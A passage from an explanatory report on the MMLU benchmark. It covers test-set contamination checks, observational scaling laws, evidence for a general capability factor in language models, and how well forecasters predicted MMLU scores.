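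More direct evidence is limited. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a check based on the order of a test's questions. A model should assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one only if it has memorised the file. To test the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included planted test sets, among them questions from MMLU. The check reliably detected test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data. They then applied it to four publicly available models and found little evidence of pervasive contamination.

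The check can miss other forms of contamination, such as questions that websites copied one at a time or reworded. It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to text, which companies often do not reveal for closed models.

In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for memorisation by having one language model rewrite the questions and a second check that each new version still tested the same thing. The first model reworded questions and options, added irrelevant context or inserted a fifth option. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and most of the other models they tried scored lower on the rewritten questions, which Zhu and colleagues suggest may be due to contamination.

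But some of the changes make a question harder even for a model that has never seen it. A fifth option gives the model another way to be wrong, and irrelevant context can mislead it. A few rewrites were also faulty, since human reviewers judged 94% of a sample equivalent to the originals and found the answer still correct in 97%. A lower score after rewriting may therefore reflect contamination but does not prove it, and neither study shows how many points contamination added to any leading model's MMLU score.

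A newer or more secret test doesn't correct for unequal practice. Access to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is restricted to prevent contamination. Newer models still led on it by 1.4 points at equal compute, and fine-tuning on unrelated multiple-choice questions reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

### How far the result reaches

The study covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the largest in the newer group has only 20 billion. The two groups overlap more in training compute than in size, because developers trained the newer models on more text. Llama 3 8B, from the newer group, took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Llama 2 70B, from the older group, took about 8.4 × 10²³. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

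The match between Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B may be a sign of progress. Training a model as small as Llama 3 8B on so much text uses compute inefficiently. By the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, its scaled compute is about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half that of Llama 2 70B. If it still does equally well, Meta probably improved its data or methods in ways the formula doesn't capture. An analysis that holds only raw compute equal would miss both this gain and the fact that the newer model is far cheaper to run.

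In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' lead did not come from test-task training. Their estimate was −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so it doesn't rule out a small real lead of about one point.

The question remains open for frontier models because outsiders can seldom fine-tune closed models under the same conditions and rarely know what data they were trained on. Training on the test task could easily explain a two-point gap between rival models, but it is unlikely to explain most of the progress between generations. GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3, about five times the average gain from fine-tuning the older open models.

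Epoch AI's prices allow a rough check of how much the effect changes the fixed-score results. If 7.3 points of every 2024 score came from practice at the format, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B would drop from 75% to 67.7%. That is still above GPT-3.5's 64.8%, so the fall in price from $20 to $0.07 would still hold. Flash-8B would just miss the 68% threshold, but the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 79% and cost $0.13, would still meet it. The lowest price at that threshold would therefore be at most $0.13 instead of $0.07. The check fails at 86%, because a model would need more than 93% to qualify and none in the dataset scored that high. The size of the correction comes from small open models and may be wrong for Gemini, but it would have to be much larger to eliminate the price trend at middling scores.

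### Does learning the format count as progress?

Whether the extra points count as progress depends on what the score is supposed to measure. For someone who wants to use a model as it is, one that understands what a question is asking for and answers in the required form is more useful than one that knows the answer but can't express it. The fine-tuning on other benchmarks raised MMLU scores, so this skill also carries over to new questions, unlike memorised answers, which help only on the test itself.

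Few people use a language model mainly to answer multiple-choice questions. If a developer raises a model's MMLU score by seven points by training it on such questions, the model probably hasn't improved as much at writing, programming or giving medical advice. Most of that gain is measurement error for an analyst who uses MMLU as a proxy for general capability. It is also mostly error for anyone choosing a base model to fine-tune for a particular job, since fine-tuning may erase the advantage.

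Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) followed up this last point in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They compared 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, not including MMLU, before and after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training data. Two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% of the time after it (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Among base models, a low loss on ordinary text before fine-tuning also predicted good results after it.

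Two of the three authors also worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent confirmation. The authors recommend fine-tuning models equally to judge their potential, and say that testing models as they are is still useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy.

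## What are observational scaling laws, and what part does MMLU play in them?

An observational scaling law uses existing public models to predict how well models will do on a hard task from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. It combines those scores into a few measures of capability, which it uses in place of training compute. The original version combined scores from eight benchmarks, including MMLU, which contributes a lot to some predictions and almost nothing to others.

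*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method because model families turn compute into capability at different rates, so no single curve of score against compute fits them all. The table lists five models from the paper's data that used similar amounts of compute. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs.

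| Model | Training compute (10²² FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 4B | 5.8 | 56.5% | 71.6% | 26.2% |
| OPT 66B | 7.1 | 27.0% | 76.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 7.2 | 41.8% | 71.8% | 23.2% |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 | 47.6% | 80.9% | 15.9% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 9.3 | 32.1% | 47.2% | 34.1% |

Qwen1.5 4B was trained with less compute than OPT 66B and scored more than twice as high on MMLU, but OPT 66B did better on HellaSwag. StarCoderBase, a model trained on code, has the best HumanEval score and the worst HellaSwag score. An analyst could account for such differences by fitting a separate curve to each model family, but most families come in only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit.

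### The three equations

Ruan and colleagues assume that a few underlying capabilities explain a model's scores on all benchmarks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. With three capabilities, S₁, S₂ and S₃, the equations are

benchmark score ≈ g₁S₁ + g₂S₂ + g₃S₃

Sₖ ≈ aₖ × log(compute) + bₖ, within one family

target score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−P)), where P = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₀

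Each benchmark has its own weights g, which are the same for every model. Each family has its own a and b, which describe its efficiency. The target is the hard task the analyst wants to predict, and its weights w are also the same for every model.

An analyst can make a prediction without the middle equation, because the capabilities can be calculated directly from benchmark scores. The method therefore also works for closed models such as GPT-4. But it requires the model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks, so to forecast a model that does not exist yet, the analyst has to predict those scores or the capabilities by other means.

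### From eight benchmarks to three capabilities

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Besides MMLU, they used ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, Winogrande (commonsense reasoning), XWinograd (a similar multilingual test) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They took most of the scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard and ran the missing tests themselves using standard procedures.

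They then applied principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

All eight benchmarks contribute to the first component, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each model family they examined, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (a perfect fit would be 1). This is weaker evidence for families with only three models, since a straight line often fits three points well. The other two components also rose with compute, but less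 regularly.

### Llama 2-equivalent compute

The number P in the third equation has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute. They ask how much compute a model from the Llama 2 family would need to reach the same P. For GSM8K, when models write out their reasoning step by step, the Llama 2 models follow the line

P = 2.04 × log₁₀(C) − 5.53

where C is compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The published formula for this task gives Qwen1.5 4B a P of −0.52, which corresponds to a predicted score of 37%. Solving for compute gives

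log₁₀(C) = (−0.52 + 5.53) / 2.04 = 2.46

so C is about 290, or 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is five times the compute Qwen1.5 4B actually used. The same calculation for OPT 66B gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of its actual compute. The conversion is specific to one target, so a model can have a high equivalent for mathematics and a low one for another task.

Inflated benchmark scores also inflate a model's Llama 2-equivalent compute. MMLU has a weight of 5.03 in this formula. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models had an average lead of 7.3 points on MMLU. If a model's MMLU score were too high by that amount, its Llama 2-equivalent compute would be about 50% too high. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination.

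### Tests on stronger and later models

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. They split the models at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of Llama 2 7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. They calculated the components from the 47 weaker models alone, so that no information about the stronger ones could leak into the predictions.

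The main targets were four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With so many models plotted, performance on these tasks followed smooth sigmoids. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than training compute or model size did. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the cutoff between weaker and stronger models to a quarter of its usual value, because too many models below the original cutoff already had nearly perfect scores.

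The advantage was smaller on other tasks. The predictions missed the trend on a task that involves writing words in phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill. Compute alone also gave reasonable predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removes noise, which would also help explain why Owen could predict aggregate scores from compute.

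Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas with the paper in May 2024. In September, they checked the formulas against 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is a more convincing test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that had not come out. The predictions for the emergent tasks remained accurate. The predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off, but still better than predictions from compute.

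### Predicting GPT-4 as an agent

The method's best-known result concerns agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues used chat models that others had already tested on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Formulas fitted to the remaining models, which all scored much lower, closely predicted the held-out models' scores.

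But a test on one or two held-out models is small. When the researchers held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions followed the trend but were somewhat too low.

### How much weight MMLU carries

Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so a formula that uses components can be rewritten to use the scores instead. The table gives the weights of MMLU and HumanEval in six of these formulas. A weight of 2 means a 10-point rise in the benchmark score adds 0.2 to P.

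| Target | MMLU weight | HumanEval weight |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 2.34 | 2.63 |
| AgentBoard | −0.10 | 3.36 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning | 5.03 | 2.58 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 1.41 | 3.63 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 5.62 |

Coding has a large weight in the predictions for both AgentBench and AgentBoard, while MMLU matters for AgentBench but has almost no effect on the prediction for AgentBoard. Each benchmark's contribution also depends on which models an analyst compares. GPT-4 scored 23 points higher than Llama 2 70B Chat on MMLU and 55 points higher on HumanEval, which adds 0.54 and 1.46 respectively to its P on AgentBench. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gains more from MMLU (0.38) than from HumanEval (0.26), because GPT-3.5 was already good at HumanEval.

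On GSM8K, MMLU's weight more than triples when models reason step by step. Models with high MMLU scores therefore tend to gain more from step-by-step reasoning, and Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that general knowledge makes the technique more effective. In their results for BIG-Bench Hard, however, MMLU's weight falls and HumanEval's rises, so the pattern isn't general.

The weights also don't reliably show which skills a task requires. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, MMLU has a weight of 2.17 and XWinograd a weight of 34.27, although XWinograd mostly tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Benchmark scores rise and fall together, so a regression on a few dozen models can give a large weight to an irrelevant test and still predict well.

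### Would MMLU alone be enough?

For weak models, MMLU alone would be a poor substitute for the components. About two-thirds of the 47 weaker models score below 28% on it, close to chance, while the same models range from 27% to 78% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is worse at separating strong models, whose scores bunch near the top. The first component combines tests of different difficulty, and Ruan and colleagues found that it separates models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

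For models well above chance, the paper doesn't show how much the other seven benchmarks add to MMLU, because Ruan and colleagues compared their predictions with ones based on compute and model size, not with ones based on MMLU alone. They did find that three components predicted more reliably than one, so a single number, whether MMLU or the first component, loses some useful information about what a model is good at.

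### Criticisms and later versions

The equation for benchmark scores is a straight line, which doesn't account for guessing. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) instead use a curve with a floor, set at 25% for MMLU. They also argue that the original method fits poorly and predicts weakly because it needs a separate scaling coefficient for every combination of model family and benchmark. In their version, extra parameters and training data have the same effect on underlying skills in every family, but each family has its own starting level. *Sloth* (2024) had already shared information across families and benchmarks in a similar way to predict a large model's scores from its size and training data.

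Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component mostly stands in for model size, and that the components fit the chosen benchmarks too closely to work well on new tasks. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. Kearns's model predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the original method. A strong link with size is expected because Ruan and colleagues designed the components as a substitute for scale. The components must measure more than size, though, because they predicted the performance of stronger models better than size did.

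Another approach again uses compute to predict scores, but only those of the best models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of open models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only about 2% of models exceed. For MMLU-Pro, the estimate at 10²⁴ FLOP was 56%. On MMLU-Pro and three of the other five benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period still fit those from the next few months. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The amount of pretraining compute may therefore predict the score developers can achieve better than it predicts any particular model's score.

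### Forecasts of agent performance

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to predict future models' benchmark scores. They first extrapolated a general measure of capability from release dates, then used a sigmoid to convert it into a benchmark score. The measures they used included the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

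They tested the methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The typical error was 8.2 points when they predicted the component from the date and then the score from the component, 9.5 points when they used Elo instead of the component, and 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from dates. The component no longer included MMLU because it came from the leaderboard's second version, which uses MMLU-Pro.

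Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their actual forecasts because nearly all leading models had ratings, and because a component calculated from benchmark scores stops rising once models saturate those benchmarks. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and that models with only simple supporting software would solve 54%. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.8% in April 2026. One model's result doesn't establish what the best agents could do, but it suggests that the 87% forecast was slightly too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

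MMLU seems less useful for predicting how well recent agents perform. *APTBench* (2025) compared base models' scores with their finished versions' results on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on questions derived from agents' work tracked those results much more closely than scores on MMLU or standard coding and mathematics tests. This does not directly contradict the GPT-4 result, since Ruan and colleagues combined several benchmarks, used the finished models' own scores and predicted results on older agent tests.

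In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) selected individual questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, instead of using whole benchmarks, and kept the 100 that best predicted scores on each of four agent tests. They predicted each of 14 leading models' scores using data from the other 13, with an average error of 3.8 points, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agent tests. MMLU supplied nearly half of the candidate questions, but few MMLU questions still separate leading models. For SWT-Bench, which asks agents to write software tests, 95 of the 100 selected questions came from three other benchmarks, on planning, visual puzzles and web pages, leaving at most five from MMLU.

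All these methods depend on which models the analyst already has data on. Song and colleagues warn that their prediction errors may grow for a model built or trained very differently from the 14. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, which estimates any of a model's missing scores from whatever scores it has. Observational scaling laws need a nearly complete table of scores, but the paper recommends them over BenchPress for predicting the performance of a model stronger than any in the data.

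## How closely did MMLU track broader capability?

MMLU ranked models well when they differed widely in size and release date, because models that scored higher on it generally did better on most other text-based tests. It ranked models released within a few months of each other much less reliably. It also didn't test several skills that have since become important, such as carrying out long tasks and using tools.

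### Evidence for a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many test scores. A single general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

The general factor in language models appears to be even stronger. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that one factor explained 85.4% of the variation. A second factor raised the total only to 87%. Ilić also drew 20 tests at random, split them into two sets of ten and calculated the general factor from each set. Over 100 repetitions, the two versions had an average correlation of 0.99.

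But most of the tests were parts of MMLU. Ilić started with its 57 subjects plus ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, then dropped the subjects on which too many models were guessing. About 20 MMLU subjects remained, so the result mainly shows that scores on MMLU's subjects are correlated with each other. The general factor explained 96% of the variation in Marketing scores and 54% in College Mathematics. Outside MMLU, it explained around 90% on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, which is better evidence that MMLU tracks something broader than its own subjects, but only 32% on TruthfulQA.

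Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analyzed 591 models' scores on 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU questions. They found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They warn that their tests covered a narrow range of abilities, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

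Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) got a different result with a more varied set of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, they analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of language model tests from Stanford, and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). MMLU, one of the 27 tasks, depended on both reasoning and comprehension, with loadings of 0.64 and 0.45 (a loading measures how strongly a test is related to a factor). An MMLU score therefore mixes two abilities that can vary separately.

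However, the reasoning factor depends mostly on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which account for nearly four-fifths of its variation. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the average on it, and no other model scored much above 1. A different sample of models might have produced different factors.

Epoch AI took a simpler approach and compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI discusses these results in relation to newer tests such as FrontierMath, so the results support the idea of a general factor but don't show how well MMLU measures it.

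### MMLU's correlations with other measures

Chatbot Arena provides a useful check on MMLU because its ratings come from people's votes on answers to their own questions. In *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.77 between MMLU scores and Arena ratings among about a dozen strong models, most of them from 2024. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93. They also built a composite of short tests, including three MMLU subjects, and it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena ratings. The sample is too small to establish that the composite tracks those ratings better than MMLU does.

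In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and MATH (a set of competition problems). One principal component explained 90% of the variation in these 19 models' scores and gave all five tests nearly equal weight.

The table shows some of MMLU's correlations with individual measures.

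| Other measure | What it tests | Correlation with MMLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 0.96 | Krakauer |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.85 | Burnell and colleagues |
| WikiFact | Recall of facts | 0.84 | Burnell and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 0.77 | Spangher and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.64 | Burnell and colleagues |
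| LSAT | Reasoning questions from law school admission tests | 0.37 | Burnell and colleagues |
| IMDB | Judging whether film reviews are positive | 0.25 | Burnell and colleagues |

These correlations depend on the models as well as the tests. In the HELM data, MMLU correlated more strongly with GSM8K than with HellaSwag. The order was reversed among the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac studied, where scores on MMLU's knowledge subjects had correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 with HellaSwag and 0.71 to 0.75 with GSM8K. A low correlation may also mean that one of the tests was too easy or too hard to separate the models.

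### Models released close together

Correlations between benchmarks across many years are high partly because models have improved so quickly. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its comparison includes METR Time Horizons, which estimates how long a task models can complete and has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test would rank those two models in the same order. The comparison also includes Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

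A correlation falls when the cases being compared are more alike, a problem statisticians call range restriction. If MMLU had a correlation of 0.9 with an ideal measure of capability across a wide population of models, MMLU scores would account for 81% of the variation in capability (0.9 squared) and leave 19% unexplained.

Now take a group of models whose MMLU scores are only a quarter as spread out. The explained variation shrinks by a factor of 4², or 16, from 0.81 to about 0.05, while the unexplained 0.19 stays the same. MMLU now accounts for 0.05 out of 0.24, or about 21%. The square root of 0.21 gives a correlation of about 0.46. The general formula is

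r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the wide population, u is the spread of the narrow group as a fraction of the wide one, and r′ is the correlation in the narrow group. It assumes that the same straight-line relation holds in both groups, with the same amount of scatter around it.

The fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.46 makes MMLU much less reliable for ranking models. If both measures follow a bell curve, the model with the higher MMLU score is the more capable one in about 86% of pairs when the correlation is 0.9, but in only 65% when it is 0.46, compared with 50% for random guessing.

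Range restriction can also explain why results seem to conflict. If the models in the Chatbot Arena comparison had half the spread of a wider population, their correlation of 0.77 would correspond to 0.92 in that population.

Rank correlations also ignore the uncertainty in each model's position, according to LMSYS (2024), the group that created Chatbot Arena. LMSYS proposed measuring separability as well, which is the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. On MMLU, two models that score around 70% must be about 1.5 points apart for their intervals not to overlap, even if both were tested the same way. Many models released in the same season were closer than that, especially once scores bunched near the ceiling.

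### Removing the effect of release dates

If MMLU correlated with other tests only because all scores rose over time, the correlations should disappear once the time trend is removed. Krakauer checked this for the 19 models with complete scores. He fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date, then correlated how far the models scored above or below each line.

Most of the relationship remained after subtracting a straight-line time trend from the scores. The average correlation among the five tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. MMLU's correlations with the other four tests were still 0.76 to 0.79, so a model that did unusually well on MMLU for its release date tended to do unusually well on mathematics, science and coding too. This is the best evidence here that MMLU reflected more than the passage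 of time, but the sample is small. A straight line may also miss some of the time trend, since scores often follow an S-shaped curve.

Krakauer also compared models released within shorter periods. The first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. A version of the analysis without GPQA gave 64% for the period after September 2024, based on only four models. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers building more specialised models. A similar decline could occur without specialisation if the later models' scores were closer together (range restriction).

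After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, including those between MMLU and HumanEval (−0.40) and between MMLU and MATH (−0.35). He sees this as further evidence of specialisation and suggests that models trade off knowledge and coding skill.

The mostly negative correlations left after removing the first component are not evidence of a trade-off. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing that component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pattern of individual correlations may still be informative.

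### Skills that MMLU omits

Because MMLU consists only of short multiple-choice questions in text, it doesn't test whether a model can:

- work on a task for hours and recover from its mistakes
- search the web, run code or use other tools
- find and fix a fault in a large software project
- understand images or video
- admit that it does not know something

The last omission affects the score directly. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions. If it guesses on the rest, it will get about a quarter of them right and score about 70%. If it declined to answer when unsure, it would score 60%, but the usual procedure doesn't allow that.

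Testing models without tools has become a bigger problem as models have changed. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. Such a test can still measure what a model remembers, but it is a weaker measure of what the model can do in normal use.

These omissions would matter less if the missing skills rose and fell with MMLU scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that they do so only partly. The analysis excluded benchmarks created before 2023, including MMLU. It covered tests of mathematics, coding, vision and agents, and its first component explained only about half the variation. Every substantial weight in that component was positive, so these more varied tests still shared a general factor.

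The second component separated models good at agent tasks from those better at vision and advanced mathematics. Its largest positive weight was for The Agent Company, which simulates office work, followed by tests of operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. Video understanding, judging simple physics from pictures and the hardest FrontierMath problems had negative weights.

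The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, and the analysts had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. But it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, and MMLU could not have revealed it because it is a text-only exam with no agent tasks.

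### Do the factors describe real abilities?

A general factor could arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

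If the deep explanation is right, an MMLU score should help predict skills that nobody has tested yet. But if the contingent explanation is right, MMLU's correlation with another skill depends on what developers choose to work on, and may weaken when their priorities change.

Researchers also disagree about whether factor analysis can identify abilities in language models. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test or statistical measure captures the ability it is supposed to.

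The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different method, argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but each generation of models differs from the last. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, because it explains none of the differences between them. Every leading model can write grammatical English, for example, so an analysis of leading models would not find a factor for grammar. The team says that changing populations and narrow sets of tests are the main reasons Ilić found one factor, Burnell and colleagues three and Epoch AI two.

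The ADeLe method rates questions on 18 abilities, including attention, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge and reasoning. Experts define levels for each ability, which are used to rate how much of that ability a question requires. Comparing these ratings with a model's right and wrong answers gives a profile of the model, which can be used to predict its results on new questions.

The team tested these predictions on 15 models, with types of task not used to build the profiles. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

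The team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro but not MMLU, measure what their designers intended. The abilities that MMLU-Pro's designers claimed to measure and those its questions turned out to measure came to six in total, with only one in both groups. ADeLe also involves judgment, since experts decide in advance which abilities to include.

Kearns agrees that the usual factor analyses are flawed but thinks they can be repaired. Users care more about abilities than about any particular benchmark, and combining several imperfect tests can reduce the effect of contamination or wrong answer keys in any one of them. Kearns's repair is to account for model size, as Kearns also proposed for observational scaling laws. When Kearns did this for the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the analysis fitted the data better and the dominant factor disappeared, leaving more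 specific abilities.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the general factor that Ilić found. The factor's correlation with parameter count was 0.48, and in the later study with Gignac the rank correlation was 0.62. Training compute might correlate with the factor more strongly.

Epoch AI suggests testing the deep and contingent explanations more directly by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, because they don't know what the models were trained on.

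## How well did forecasters predict MMLU scores?

Most forecasters expected MMLU scores to rise more slowly than they did. The first organised forecast missed the June 2022 record by ten points. Of three forecasts made in mid-2022 for June 2023, two came within five points and one was 14 points too low. These forecasters had to judge which models companies would release, when, and what scores those models would get, rather than fit curves to known compute figures.

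### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who supervised Hendrycks's doctoral work, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasts covered the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MMLU and MATH test language models, and the other two test computer vision. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each gave a probability distribution, so Steinhardt could check how close the central estimate was and whether the result fell within the range forecasters considered plausible.

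For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 57.1% on MMLU. By then, Chinchilla had scored 67.5% on the leaderboard Steinhardt used, and that score was outside their 90% interval. They missed by far more on MATH, predicting 12.7% when the result was 50.3%. Their two vision forecasts were each within four points of the result, one too high and one too low, so they did not underestimate every benchmark.

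The MATH result also depended on a single paper. Google published its Minerva model one day before the deadline, according to Planned Obsolescence's 2023 blog post *Language models surprised us*. The best published score before that was about 7%. If Google had published it two days later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecast for June 2023. By then Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, had opened the same questions, and Hypermind was still taking forecasts.

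| Forecast from July 2022 | Median for June 2023 | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 83% | 86.4% | 3.4 |
| Steinhardt | 82% | 86.4% | 4.4 |
| Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 |

GPT-4 set the record of 86.4%. In his review a year later, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) placed the result at the 66th percentile of his own distribution, so he had given about a two-in-three chance to a score that high or lower. He judged the Metaculus forecast slightly better than his. The Metaculus median in the table comes from a comment on the LessWrong copy of his forecast post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

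The MMLU result was far outside the distribution that Hypermind's forecasters gave. They had until mid-August to make their forecasts, a month longer than Steinhardt, and could have read his reasoning. They did better on MATH, where the result of 69.6% fell within their range.

This ranking depends on when GPT-4 was released. Before GPT-4, the record was Flan-PaLM's 75.2%, between the 18th and 25th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast and less than three points above Hypermind's median. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4 until July 2023 and no other model had come close to it, Hypermind would have had the best forecast of the three.

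### Steinhardt's reasoning

In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) published his reasoning in advance, so readers can check whether he was right for the right reasons. He made the forecast in a one-hour exercise with his research group.

The forecasters estimated that scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. To allow for some slowdown, they assumed that scores would rise at 75% of that rate, or 10.8 points over the year.

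They then considered what a developer could gain by combining the strengths of two existing models. Minerva, which Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text, scored 75.0% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance of happening, but treated 74.2% as the effective starting point, because the methods already existed. Hypermind's median was below even that figure.

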